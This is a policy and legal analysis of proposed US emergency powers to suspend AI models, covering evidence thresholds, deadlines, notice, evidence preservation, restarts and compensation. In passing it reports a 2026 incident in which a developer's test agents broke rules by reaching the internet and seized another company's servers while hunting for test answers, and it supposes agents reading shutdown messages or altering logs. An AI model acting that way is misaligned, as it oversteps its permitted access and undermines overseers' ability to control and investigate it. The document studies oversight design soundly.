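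Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that the sponsor of H.R. 9917 unveiled the bill on July 23 in response to the breach. But the bill's text has a drafting date of July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack. That may explain why the bill's testing exclusion fits the breach so badly.

OpenAI could argue that no covered incident occurred because everything its agents did was part of structured testing. The government would answer that another company's live servers are not a controlled environment. The bill requires a controlled environment for red-teaming, but it does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI might win.

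Some exclusion is sensible, because developers would have a reason to test less if a bad test result could lead to a shutdown. Congress could keep the exclusion for tests that stay inside their intended environment and remove it as soon as a model gets out.

Officials would also have received information late under the bill, which would give a covered company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. If that period had started with the alert on June 27, the report would have been due on July 12, the day after agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

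The FRONTIER Act has no general exclusion for testing and covers internal use. But the Secretary would have needed to find that the agents posed a catastrophic risk. OpenAI would have disputed that finding because the agents were looking for test answers. The Secretary could have replied that agents able to take over production servers might do far more damage at their next target.

Kelley (2026) reported in August, in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who cosponsored the act, wanted to add language on containing models after the breach. The bill could do this, for example, by making a model's escape from a restricted environment sufficient grounds for a suspension. Officials could prove an escape from network records without predicting a catastrophe. The power should probably cover only a short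 halt of the model that escaped, since many escapes will be minor.

### Matching the evidence to the order

For a halt of a few hours, a specific warning sign should be enough if someone has checked for an obvious innocent explanation. For a halt of several days, officials should reasonably believe that the danger is real and that the machines they want to stop are the source. They should rely on at least two pieces of evidence that could not both be wrong for the same reason. For a halt of several weeks, the danger should be more likely than not, and the developer should have seen the evidence and had a chance to answer it.

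The evidence required should also depend on how much disruption the halt would cause. Stopping one internal test needs less evidence than switching off a public service that hospitals use, even if both halts last a day. On June 27, OpenAI's responders had a confirmed warning sign, a known source and a way to stop it with little disruption. Under these standards, they would have had enough evidence to pause the test two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

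## How long should a suspension last, and who must be told?

Officials may not gather the evidence needed for a long suspension unless the law sets deadlines. Of the two July bills, the FRONTIER Act gives every order an end date but keeps nearly all disputes out of court for the first weeks, while H.R. 9917 sets no end date but lets the company go to court immediately.

### The FRONTIER Act's timetable

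Suppose the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives were law, and the Secretary of Commerce served a provisional order on March 1, 2027. The order stops a developer's work on the 100,000 chips assumed earlier, which cost $6 million a day to rent. The developer waits until the last day to request a hearing, and the Secretary uses all the time the bill allows.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Rent since March 1 |
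|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The provisional order takes effect | $0 |
| March 4 | Deadline for sending Congress a copy | $18 million |
| March 11 | Deadline for requesting a hearing | $60 million |
| April 10 | Deadline for the Secretary's decision after the hearing | $240 million |
| April 15 | The provisional order lapses, if no final order has replaced it | $270 million |
| July 13 | A final order issued on April 14 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it | $804 million |

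Each renewal can last up to 90 days and needs a new written finding based on the facts at that time. The bill does not limit the number of renewals.

The developer can shorten the provisional order by applying early, because the order lapses seven days after the Secretary's decision if no final order has replaced it. A developer that applied on March 1 would get a decision by March 31, so the order could last only until April 7. Applying on March 11 would not help, because the seven days would end after the 45-day limit. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan mentions only the 45-day limit.

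The bill sets no penalty if the Secretary misses the 30-day deadline for a decision. But if the Secretary still had not decided by April 15, the Secretary could not issue a final order. The Secretary also could not issue a second provisional order unless the facts had changed materially.

The developer could also apply for rescission (cancellation) of all or part of the order. The Secretary would have to answer within 14 days, and would have to rescind the order if its stated conditions were met or the imminent danger had passed. This route is faster than a hearing, but the bill puts the burden of proof on the Secretary only at the hearing. After one refusal, the Secretary could summarily reject a later application that relied on the same facts, so a developer might do better to fix the fault before applying.

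After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington. The court would have to set a schedule within 10 days but would have no deadline for ruling. Judges can normally pause a government order while they consider it, if the challenger is likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. The FRONTIER Act seems to remove that option, because it allows a stay only if the court determines that the order is unlawful.

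Many disputes would end before a court could hear them. For example, the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models after 18 days, before any court could have reviewed a provisional order.

The exception for constitutional claims covers only a claim that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the act, violates the Constitution. It may not cover a developer's claim that the Secretary punished it for its political speech, because that claim challenges one particular use of the power. A judge might still hear the case, since the Supreme Court said in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must be clear if it wants to bar constitutional claims. But the government could answer that the bill is clear, because it lists the claims that may proceed and forbids the rest. Congress should add retaliation claims to the list, because developers with such claims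 have the most to lose from waiting.

The revised FRONTIER Act may change these time limits, but Targeted News Service reports that Trahan's November summary came out before the full text. Deadlines would matter even more in the SAFE AI Act because, as Hashim and colleagues report, its halting orders would be available well before most of its other measures. Officials might have to judge emergencies before the new testing system could supply much evidence.

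### An order with no end date

H.R. 9917, the other U.S. House of Representatives bill, has a much shorter timetable. If the Secretary of Homeland Security issued an order on March 1, the company would have until March 3 to ask for reconsideration. The order would stay in force during that time. If the Secretary had not answered by March 8, the request would count as refused. The company could petition the federal appeals court in Washington until April 30.

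The bill does not require the company to ask for reconsideration first. The company could petition the court on March 1 and request an emergency stay under the court's ordinary rules. It should probably choose one route at a time, because that court usually rejects a petition as premature while the same company's request for reconsideration is pending. The company would still reach a judge weeks sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, which has many more procedural protections.

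The bill's main defect is that it sets no expiry date for an order and no procedure for lifting one. If the company fixed the fault in June, the April 30 deadline for going to court would have passed, and no clause would oblige the Secretary to review the case. The company could sue over the Secretary's refusal to withdraw the order, arguing that it was no longer proportionate to the incident, but a court might rule that the company should have petitioned by the deadline. A cautious company would therefore petition against every order, even if it expected to settle the matter with officials.

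### How judges handle emergencies

Federal judges can already issue a temporary restraining order (TRO) without hearing from both sides, to keep a situation under control until they can hold a proper hearing. Under Rule 65(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party seeking a TRO without notifying the other side must give specific, sworn facts showing that irreparable injury would occur before the other side could be heard. The party's lawyer must also explain in writing what efforts were made to give notice and why the court should not require it.

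A TRO issued this way expires within 14 days. The judge can extend it by the same period for good cause, or for longer if the other side agrees. The other side can ask the judge to cancel it on two days' notice, or less if the judge allows. If a TRO runs past these limits, higher courts can treat it as a preliminary injunction, which the losing side can appeal.

On the dates above, a TRO issued on March 1 would last until March 15, or March 29 with an extension. The developer could be in court by March 3, after losing $12 million in rent. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could lose about $264 million before a final order allowed it to go to court.

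Experts may need more than two weeks to test a frontier model, but the government would not have to finish its tests within the 14-day limit. After a hearing, the judge can issue a preliminary injunction that lasts until trial, so the limit mainly determines when officials must first defend their evidence. If the evidence is still incomplete but the danger is serious, the judge can keep the machines off. Congress could follow this approach and shorten the FRONTIER Act's provisional order to 14 days without forcing anyone to restart a dangerous workload. British officials have a similar period, seven working days, to answer a bank about a suspicious payment.

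### What happened to India's time limits

India has tried setting deadlines without involving a judge. Its governments regularly order telecom companies to cut off mobile or internet service during unrest. These companies are a fairly close parallel to compute providers because they carry out orders they did not request, against customers who may have done nothing wrong.

Rules issued in 2017 let the home secretary of the national government or of a state order a suspension. If that is impossible, a senior deputy can sign, but the order lapses unless the secretary confirms it within 24 hours. The order must give reasons, and a review committee must meet within five working days to decide whether it is lawful. The committee consists entirely of senior civil servants from the government that issued the order. In 2020 the national government limited each order to 15 days.

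In August 2019 the authorities cut off phone and internet service in Jammu and Kashmir while the national government ended the region's special constitutional status. Anuradha Bhasin, executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, challenged the shutdown in court. It had made producing the newspaper almost impossible. The government did not submit all of its orders even to the court.

In *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that an indefinite internet suspension is unlawful and that any suspension must be necessary and proportionate. Governments must publish their suspension orders so that people can challenge them, and a committee must review the orders every seven days. The court told officials to reconsider their own orders rather than restoring service itself. High-speed mobile internet did not return to all of Jammu and Kashmir until February 2021, about 18 months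 after the shutdown began.

Compliance since then has been poor. Human Rights Watch and the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, reported in 2023 that 11 of the 18 Indian states that had shut down the internet in the previous three years had not published their orders. In December 2021 a parliamentary committee found that neither the telecom department nor the home ministry kept records of shutdowns, so the national government could not say how many there had been or whether anyone had reviewed them.

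Officials also got around the time limit by issuing one order after another. In 2023 the state of Manipur kept mobile internet off for most of the time between May and early December, using orders that each lasted only days. New national rules in 2024 expressly included the duty to publish orders but kept the 15-day limit and the review by officials.

The FRONTIER Act deals with part of this problem, since it bars a second provisional order on the same facts. But the Secretary could renew a final order indefinitely, and would make each new finding. A court could review every renewal, but only under the lenient test that applies to any final order. A judge should have to approve any extension beyond the first 90 days.

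| Procedure | First time limit | Extension | Earliest outside review | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | 45 days | Final orders of 90 days, renewable without limit | A court, after the final order | Final orders, renewals and rescissions |
| H.R. 9917 | None | Not needed | An appeals court, immediately | Not required |
| Rule 65(b) | 14 days | Up to 14 more days, or longer by consent | A judge decides from the start | Entered in the court record |
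| India's telecom rules | 15 days | A new order | The courts, if someone sues | Required, but often neglected |

If officials fail to publish an order on time, it would be safer for the law to require a court hearing within two days, with the order still in force, than to cancel the order automatically. Automatic cancellation would give officials a strong reason to meet the deadline, but a clerical mistake could then allow a dangerous model to restart.

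### Who else could challenge an order?

Only the developer could request a hearing or apply for rescission under the FRONTIER Act. Under H.R. 9917, only the covered entity that received the order could ask for reconsideration or appeal. Neither bill mentions a compute provider that loses rental income or a hospital that can no longer use its software.

The FRONTIER Act does not specify who may challenge a final order in court, so the general rules on standing would apply. A plaintiff must have suffered a concrete injury that the government caused and that a court could remedy. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), fuel producers challenged federal approval of California's vehicle emission rules. The rules applied to carmakers, but the Supreme Court let the producers sue because the rules were likely to reduce their fuel sales.

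A compute provider is in much the same position as those fuel producers, because an order against its customer reduces demand for its chips. It would have a good case for standing if its contract canceled the rent during a suspension. If it could keep billing the customer, as AWS's standard contract allows, it would have to rely on another injury, such as the cost of complying with an order that also binds it.

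A hospital could point to canceled appointments or delayed test results. It would also have to show that a ruling in its favor would probably bring the model back, which might be difficult if the developer had already agreed to keep it offline.

Both would face an objection based on *Block v. Community Nutrition Institute* (1984), in which consumers wanted to challenge federal orders that raised the price of milk. The law gave milk processors a detailed procedure for objecting but did not mention consumers, so the Supreme Court concluded that Congress had meant to bar consumers from challenging the orders in court. Government lawyers could make the same argument about a bill that gives hearings only to developers. Their argument would be even stronger under H.R. 9917, which names the company that may appeal.

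The Court expected the milk processors to protect consumers' interests to some extent, but AI developers might not do the same for customers such as hospitals. A developer that needs the government's goodwill might accept a long suspension in return for concessions on another product, and its customers would have no say.

A provider could also face penalties under an order it had no right to contest. The FRONTIER Act bars anyone in an enforcement case from questioning the validity of a final order. A provider could deny that it had acted in concert with the developer, but it could not argue in its defense that the order was unlawful. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld a similar bar in wartime price controls, partly because the defendants could have contested the rules earlier through a separate procedure. A provider without access to the developer's hearing could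 argue that it never had that chance.

Letting every user of a popular model demand a hearing would overwhelm the agency. A workable compromise would give compute providers and essential services the right to submit written evidence and request an exemption or a narrower order. The agency could have 48 hours to reply, during which the order would stay in force. Anyone who might have to pay a penalty should also be able to challenge the order's validity in court.

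### Telling the developer, the hospital and the public

The developer should normally hear first, because it may be able to fix the problem without a suspension. The FRONTIER Act requires advance notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too imminent, in which case the chance must come promptly afterward. However, warning the developer can be a mistake. An employee helping an attacker could copy the model's weights before the machines stop, and an AI agent that can read the company's messages might find out about the shutdown as soon as the staff do. In these cases, officials should telephone the provider and a few named people at the developer.

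Dependent services need different information. H.R. 9917 would require the covered entity, "to the extent practicable", to tell each operator and user about the order and how it might affect them. The FRONTIER Act includes no such duty.

Even H.R. 9917's notice might not reach a hospital that buys scheduling software from a company that accesses the model through a cloud reseller. The developer would know the reseller, the reseller would know the software company, and only the software company would know about the hospital. The compute provider might know only the developer. Each company in the chain would have to pass the notice on, and someone would need to test this before an emergency.

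California's electricity companies face a similar problem when they sometimes cut power to prevent wildfires. State guidelines ask them to warn hospitals and other critical facilities 48 to 72 hours ahead where possible, and other customers 24 to 48 hours ahead. Everyone should also get messages when the power goes off and before it returns. In three shutoffs in the fall of 2019, Pacific Gas and Electric gave no advance notice to about 50,000 customers, including about 1,100 with medical needs. State regulators later penalized it $106 million.

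An AI emergency would rarely allow 48 hours' warning, but the priority list is worth copying. Essential services could register an emergency contact with their software suppliers, who would pass it to the developer. Those contacts would receive the first message, even if only minutes before the suspension. It should say which service is stopping, when the next update is due and whether a substitute is available.

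Officials may have good reasons to withhold the details from the public. In the Fable 5 case, publishing the jailbreak would have shown criminals how to use it, possibly on other companies' models too. An announcement could also warn an attacker who was controlling the model. It would probably move share prices, so anyone who knew about the order would have to be barred from trading until the order became public.

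A suspension is hard to hide, because users notice as soon as the model stops responding. Officials should confirm it the same day, name the legal power they used and give the date by which they must renew or lift the order. They can explain the technical reasons later. American securities rules offer a precedent for temporary secrecy. A listed company must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material, but the attorney general can delay disclosure, initially for up to 30 days, if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

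The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to publish final orders and justify any redactions, but sets no deadline for publication. Hosting companies in the EU already have to give reasons when they remove a customer's material, and a developer that loses access to 100,000 chips should get at least as full an explanation.

### Stopping without destroying the evidence

An orderly suspension saves the model, the records of what it did and as much of the customer's work as possible. Unlike H.R. 9917, section 8 of the FRONTIER Act doesn't mention preserving weights or records. The Secretary would have to make preservation a condition of the order, and the power of "restricting" a model's use might not cover this.

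Saving the model need not take long. A model with a trillion parameters fills 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a full training checkpoint, at 16 bytes per parameter, would fill 16 terabytes. A storage system that writes 100 gigabytes a second could save the checkpoint in under three minutes. Keeping it would cost about $320 a month at 2 cents per gigabyte, a tiny fraction of the $6 million daily rent. These figures are illustrative, but even a checkpoint ten times larger would take less than half an hour to save.

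Developers are used to restarting large training jobs. Meta reported 466 interruptions over 54 days while training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips. That is nearly nine a day, yet the cluster still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. A sudden halt would be a familiar kind of event, though an expensive one for a developer that had saved its work badly.

The records are easier to lose, because an AI agent's current instructions and recent steps may exist only in the machines' working memory, which a power cut erases. If there is time, the provider should first block the network so the agent can do no more harm outside, then let investigators copy the memory, and only then shut the machines down. It should also turn off automatic deletion and keep its own traffic records, because an agent that can alter the developer's logs may not be able to reach the provider's.

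A saved copy of a dangerous model is still dangerous if someone steals it. The provider should keep it encrypted and separate from the developer's other files, and require two people to approve before anyone opens it. The developer should hold the encryption keys unless investigators suspect the developer itself.

### Keeping essential services running

Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and whether to require that companies be able to move dependent operations to "a backup system or an earlier version" of the model. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) noted that an order could slow a model down instead of stopping it. Slowing it could leave enough capacity for hospitals, provided that the remaining use was safe.

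An older model is often the most practical substitute. The FRONTIER Act would usually allow one, because an order covers later modifications of the named model but does not cover the earlier model it came from unless the order says so. Officials would need to check that the older model does not have the same fault. Hospitals would also have to test it in advance, since software written for one model may work badly with another.

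The substitute also needs chips to run on, and the provider would switch those off if it cut power to the whole cluster. In the example, leaving 10,000 of the 100,000 chips on would keep $600,000 a day of computing available for essential users. Hospitals should still be able to work without any AI model. American hospitals already have to plan for losing access to electronic patient records, and could include AI services in the same drills.

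### Restarting in stages

The FRONTIER Act would require each order to state the conditions for lifting it and to describe any repair that would remove the danger. The Secretary could lift an order in part, for example by letting the developer test a model internally while the public service stayed off. H.R. 9917 has no equivalent, so a company might comply for weeks without knowing what it had to fix.

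A cautious restart could follow these steps:

1. The developer runs the saved copy on isolated machines and shows that the repair works.
2. An outside evaluator repeats the tests, including some that the developer has not seen.
3. A small group of users gets access, and the developer watches for the original problem.
4. The service returns to everyone else, with a rule for stopping it again if the problem recurs.

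A training run may need to resume from a checkpoint saved before the problem appeared and repeat some of the work. Hospitals present a harder choice, because they need the service most and would suffer most if the repair failed. Those with a working substitute should probably stay on it until the third step has gone well.

The order should set a deadline for officials to respond at each step. The June dispute was settled in private letters, so other developers did not know what officials would require of them. Publishing the conditions would give developers that information and make it harder for officials to add unrelated demands during the negotiations.

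The provider must also have the chips available when the order ends. During a suspension of several months, it would want to rent them to someone else, which would cut the losses but could leave the developer without machines to restart on. For an order of up to two weeks, the provider should reserve them for the developer. After that, it could rent them out on the interruptible terms that cloud companies already use for spare capacity, and take them back within hours once officials lift the order.

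## Who should pay when a suspension proves wrong?

Immunity stops a developer from suing its compute provider, but someone still bears the loss from the idle chips. Rent on the assumed cluster of 100,000 chips is $270 million for 45 days. At the revenue assumed earlier, the developer would miss about $450 million in sales over the same period. The two figures overlap, because the developer would have paid the rent out of those sales. If the developer still owes rent during the suspension, it loses roughly the whole $450 million. If the contract cancels the rent, the provider loses $270 million and the developer loses the remaining $180 million.

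Neither U.S. House bill H.R. 9917 nor the July FRONTIER Act would reimburse either company. Anyone seeking money from the government would have to rely on the Constitution.

### What the Constitution requires

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking private property "for public use, without just compensation". Courts apply this rule strictly when officials seize or occupy property, but much more leniently when officials only restrict what the owner may do with it, as a suspension order would.

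The main precedent on closing a business is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close, hoping their miners and machinery would move to copper and other metals the war effort needed. The order lasted almost 33 months. Several mining companies later sued, and the government estimated that losing could cost it $30 million to $60 million.

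The companies lost. Officials had not occupied or run the mines, and they had not wanted the gold. By contrast, the U.S. Supreme Court held in 1951 that a coal mine's owner was entitled to compensation after the government seized and operated the mine to avert a strike.

The gold companies also argued that the closure was pointless, and few of their miners moved to the other mines. The Court accepted that officials had made a reasoned decision at the time. It relied heavily on the war, in which other people were losing their lives, so a developer could argue that an AI emergency in peacetime is different. However, a developer whose model looked dangerous would get less sympathy than the owners of harmless gold mines.

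The government may not have to pay even for property it destroys deliberately. As Japanese forces approached Manila in December 1941, the US Army demolished several oil companies' terminals. The government paid for the fuel and vehicles but not for the terminals, and in *United States v. Caltex* (1952) the Supreme Court held that it did not owe compensation for them. Officials who erased a model's weights to keep an attacker from stealing them would cite that case.

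In the leading peacetime case, *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), a planning agency had banned most building on some land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months. The owners argued that a total ban always requires compensation, even if it is temporary. The Supreme Court disagreed and told judges to weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. It suggested that a ban of more than a year might deserve special skepticism. A 45-day halt would fall well short of that and use up about 2.5% of a five-year chip lease. A lawyer at the Pacific Legal Foundation, a property rights group, surveyed more than 200 state court cases under this balancing test and found that owners almost always lost, according to Multifamily Dive.

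A developer that rents its chips would also face the argument that the government had only frustrated its contract for computing, not taken it. In *Omnia v. United States* (1923), a company had a valuable contract to buy steel, but the government requisitioned the steelmaker's whole output. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel but only frustrated the contract, so the buyer received no compensation.

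### Does the landlords' victory help?

One recent case went the other way. In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) temporarily banned many evictions to slow the spread of COVID-19. The Supreme Court later indicated that the agency had almost certainly exceeded its powers, and landlords sued for compensation. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit let the claim proceed by a vote of two to one in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024).

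The government had argued that it owed nothing because the order was unauthorized. That argument has a long history. Only Congress can commit public money, so an official acting without authority may not be able to create a debt. The majority held that an unlawful order can still create a debt if officials issued it in good faith, within their normal duties and without breaking an explicit prohibition.

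This helps a developer whose suspension rested on an honest misreading of the statute, but not against the worst abuses. If the Pentagon halted a model in defiance of the July FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause, it would be violating an explicit prohibition, so the developer might have no claim for compensation. An order from the wrong official could raise the same problem. The *Darby* opinion discusses a 1920 case in which an army general took a company's property before the Secretary of War, who alone had the power to take it, gave his approval. The government owed nothing for the period before that approval.

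*Darby*'s finding of a physical taking is harder to apply to computing. The court treated the eviction ban as a physical taking because landlords had to keep tenants they were entitled to remove, but a suspension order puts nobody else on the developer's machines. It looks more like the federal government telling a California water district to divert less water from a river. An appeals court called that "nonpossessory government activity", and the Supreme Court declined to review the ruling in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines California Water District's Takings Case* (2026).

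Courts still disagree about whether eviction bans are takings that require compensation. The Supreme Court declined to settle the question in a case from the Ninth Circuit, over a dissent by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch (Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Won't Be Taking on This Takings Case*). In August 2026, a federal judge in Seattle dismissed a similar lawsuit against Washington State and several cities (Law360's *Wash. Landlords' COVID-19 Eviction Moratorium Suit Tossed*).

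The *Darby* landlords are nevertheless close to being paid. *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win* (Poist, 2025) reports that the full appeals court refused by 7 votes to 3 to rehear the case, and that the government let its November 2025 deadline for going to the Supreme Court pass. Multifamily Dive reported in 2026 that the two sides were negotiating a settlement for about 1,800 landlords. They were still arguing about how to calculate the losses six years after the ban began, and one of the landlords' lawyers expected the settlement to cost roughly $1 billion.

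### How much could a developer win?

A flooding case suggests that even a successful claim would recover only part of the loss. During Hurricane Harvey in 2017, two federal dams near Houston held back so much water that it flooded private homes upstream. In *Ablan v. United States* (2025), the Federal Circuit held that the flooding was a taking. The opinion is attached to the Solicitor General's *Application for a Further Extension of Time* (2026), in which he asked for more time to decide whether to appeal.

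The government had pleaded necessity, the old rule that officials may destroy a house without paying if they need to stop a fire. The court limited that defense to unforeseeable emergencies and rejected it here because engineers had known for decades that a large storm would flood land the government had chosen not to buy. An AI emergency would be more like the fire, since officials would rarely know in advance which developer's model would fail. But in *TrinCo v. United States* (2013), a case about timber burned to fight wildfires, the same court had said that necessity requires an actual emergency. A developer whose model proved harmless could argue that no emergency existed.

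The *Ablan* homeowners could recover the value of what the government took and of the belongings the flood destroyed. They could not recover lost rental income or the cost of living elsewhere, and the court deducted disaster aid they had already received. But one tenant who lost a below-market lease was paid the difference between the rent and the market price for the remaining six months.

Suppose the developer pays $2.50 per chip-hour when the market price is $3. Under the tenant's formula, a developer that lost 100,000 chips for 45 days would receive $54 million, a fifth of the rent on those chips for that period. It would get nothing for its lost sales.

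A developer that lost 45 days of computing would very probably lose a takings case. Its chances would improve if officials used the chips for their own work or kept them off for years. Other legal routes are no better. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can cancel an unlawful federal order but generally cannot award damages. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some negligence claims against the government but excludes decisions that involve policy judgment, even when officials abuse their discretion.

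### Laws that pay without a constitutional claim

Congress can provide more compensation than the Constitution requires, and it has done so for other emergencies. Under the federal Superfund law, the Environmental Protection Agency can order a company to clean up pollution that may be an imminent and substantial danger. The company generally cannot challenge the order in court first, and refusing without good cause can bring daily fines and triple damages. If the company obeys, 42 U.S.C. 9606(b)(2) gives it 60 days after finishing the work to request its reasonable costs, with interest. To recover them, it must prove that it was not liable for the pollution. A liable company can still recover the cost of any work that was arbitrary or unlawful for the agency to require. If the agency refuses to pay, the company has 30 days to sue.

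This sequence suits a suspension well, because the machines stop first and the parties argue about money later. The burden of proof fits less well, because a company can show that it never owned a polluted site, but a developer would struggle to show that its model would have stayed harmless. The cleanup law also covers the cost of doing work, whereas most of the losses from a suspension come from work that couldn't be done.

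When the Agriculture Department orders animals destroyed to control a disease, 7 U.S.C. 8306 requires it to pay their market value, minus any compensation from other sources. Farmers do not have to prove that the order was a mistake, and the department pays for healthy animals as well as sick ones. The department's valuation is final, so farmers cannot contest the amount in court. Owners who broke certain disease-control or import rules can lose the payment, and the department does not pay for the months when a barn stands empty.

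Paying farmers also makes them less likely to hide an outbreak. A developer that expected some compensation might report a warning sign sooner, which could be worth more to officials than the payment costs. But the statute provides payment for destruction, and suspending a model doesn't destroy it. Suspension is closer to a farm quarantine, in which the owner usually bears the loss of income.

Private companies that want an emergency injunction often have to put up money in advance. Rule 65(c) requires security to cover the losses of anyone "wrongfully enjoined". Nintendo posted $15 million while it tried to keep a rival's game accessory off the market. It lost the case, and the rival collected the whole sum without having to show that Nintendo had acted unreasonably.

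The rule exempts the United States, and British law often exempts public bodies too. In *Financial Services Authority v Sinaloa Gold* (2013), a regulator had frozen the accounts of a company it suspected of share fraud. Barclays, which held the accounts, wanted the regulator to promise to cover any losses the order caused the bank. The UK Supreme Court refused to require this, reasoning that a regulator acts from public duty and that fear of liability might discourage it. The regulator did accept responsibility for third parties' costs of carrying out the order. A compute provider is in Barclays' position, so covering its costs of carrying out a suspension order is a sensible minimum.

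European sanctions law allows damages, but they are hard to win. In 2011 the EU froze the assets of Safa Nicu Sepahan, an Iranian engineering company, for allegedly supplying a nuclear site. The EU never produced evidence for the allegation. In 2014 the EU's General Court canceled the freeze and awarded the company €50,000 for the harm to its reputation, less than the price of fifteen minutes on the assumed cluster. The company had asked for more than €7 million, but the court found it had not proved its financial losses. The EU's highest court upheld the result in 2017.

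| Model | Who pays | What the payment covers | What the claimant must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Takings Clause | The Treasury | Value of the property, but not lost profits | A taking, which a temporary ban on use rarely amounts to |
| US cleanup orders | A federal fund, partly financed by taxes on oil and chemicals | Reasonable cost of the work, with interest | It was not liable, or the required work was arbitrary or unlawful |
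| US livestock orders | The Agriculture Department | Market value of the animals | Ownership, but no mistake |
| Injunction security | The private party that asked for the injunction | Proven losses, up to the security | It had a right to do what the court stopped |
| EU sanctions | The EU | Proven losses and harm to reputation | A serious breach of law that caused the loss |

### Mistaken in hindsight, or unreasonable at the time?

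A suspension can be a good decision and still turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose officials face separate warnings about 20 workloads, and each warning has a 5% chance of being real. Each real danger would do $1 billion of harm, and a three-day halt would prevent half of it. Halting all 20 workloads would cost $360 million in rent and prevent $500 million of harm on average. The officials should order every halt, although 19 of them will probably prove unnecessary.

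Those 19 developers would share $342 million if the law required compensation for every halt that proves unnecessary, but they would get nothing if it required compensation only for unreasonable decisions. The first rule is fairer because the developers would have lost their machines to protect everyone else, and the Supreme Court has said that the Takings Clause exists to stop government from "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens". The public also gains enough from the halts to afford the payments.

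It is difficult to prove that a suspension was wrong. A model that officials stopped before it did any harm may look exactly like a harmless one, and a developer that repaired the fault during the suspension has changed the evidence. A compensation scheme could avoid this problem by basing payment on events that anyone can check, such as a provisional order lapsing without a final order or a court setting the order aside.

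Officials might then issue a weak final order just to avoid paying. An independent panel should therefore be able to award compensation even after a final order, if it finds that the danger was never real. The panel should award nothing to a developer whose own carelessness caused the alarm. For example, OpenAI would have had little claim to compensation if officials had halted its tests after its agents broke the rules by accessing the internet.

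A developer should receive more if the decision to suspend its workload was unreasonable. If officials ignored evidence that the model was safe, named the wrong developer without checking, or acted to punish a critic, the developer should recover its lost profits as well as the rent. This right should apply even if the order broke an explicit prohibition, which would close the gap that *Darby* leaves.

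### Would officials hesitate if they had to pay?

The case against compensation is that it could make officials wait too long, because their agency would pay for unnecessary halts but get little credit for preventing a disaster. Suppose the agency counts only a tenth of the harm it prevents and pays the full $18 million rent for each unnecessary three-day halt. Using the figures above, it would wait until the chance of danger passed about 26%, rather than the 3.6% threshold given earlier.

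The sums could also exceed an agency's budget. The Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, the power used against Anthropic in June, had a budget of about $191 million for fiscal 2024, while one mistaken 45-day order would cost $270 million in rent alone. According to Poist, the dissenting judge in *Darby* warned that the eviction ban could cost the government more than $50 billion. The landlords' lawyer now expects about a fiftieth of that.

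But an agency that pays nothing and is blamed only for failing to act has a reason to suspend on even slight suspicion. It also has little reason to lift an order promptly, because someone else pays the $6 million for each extra day.

Compensation payments may influence officials less than either argument implies. Daryl Levinson argued in *Making Government Pay* (2000) that governments respond to political incentives, so a payment from the treasury may not change their behavior as it would a company's. The federal government pays most court judgments from a central account called the Judgment Fund, so the agency that made the mistake may never notice the payment.

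Congress could reconcile the two concerns by having a central fund pay nearly all the compensation and the agency pay a small share from its own budget. A 5% share of $270 million is $13.5 million, enough to make the agency ask whether it still needs the order but not enough to cripple the agency. The agency should pay nothing for the first day, because officials know least then and a short halt does the least damage.

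### Caps, insurance and an industry fund

Congress would probably want to limit what the government might owe. A cap of $100 million per order would cover about 17 days' rent on the assumed cluster. After that, a longer suspension would cost the government nothing more, so it would lose its financial reason to end the suspension just as the developer's losses became severe. Capping each day's payment instead would avoid this problem.

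Insurance could cover some of the rest. Many business policies pay for income lost because of a government order, but usually only if nearby physical damage prompted the order. American insurers won most of the lawsuits over pandemic closures on similar grounds. Cyber policies often exclude official seizures and shutdowns. An insurer could write a special policy for AI developers, but it would have almost no past suspensions to base the price on. It would also have to trust what the developer said about its own safety.

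An industry fund would spread the cost more widely. A customer with 100,000 chips pays about $2.2 billion a year in rent. If ten customers of that size each contributed 0.1% of their rent, the fund would collect $22 million a year and take about twelve years to cover one mistaken 45-day suspension. At 1%, it would take about fifteen months. Developers could instead pay only after a loss, as American nuclear operators must do if the damage from an accident exceeds their insurance.

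Developers would object to paying for the government's errors, particularly when the money went to a competitor. They have a point, since compensation gives officials no added reason to be careful if the industry pays all of it. But the industry creates the risk that makes emergency powers necessary, and it benefits if the public trusts that someone can stop a dangerous model. Splitting the cost of the fund between an industry levy and the Treasury seems fair.

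### Hospitals and other users

Users' losses could exceed the developer's. If a million businesses each lost $20 a day without a model, a 45-day suspension would cost them $900 million. Most would have no claim against the government, because it took nothing from them. Their contracts with the developer would usually exclude lost profits.

Paying all of the suspended developer's customers would be impractical. A claim for $900 would cost almost as much to check as to pay, and many businesses would switch to another model within hours. The developer should instead refund subscriptions for the days its service was offline, and the compensation scheme should count those refunds among the developer's losses.

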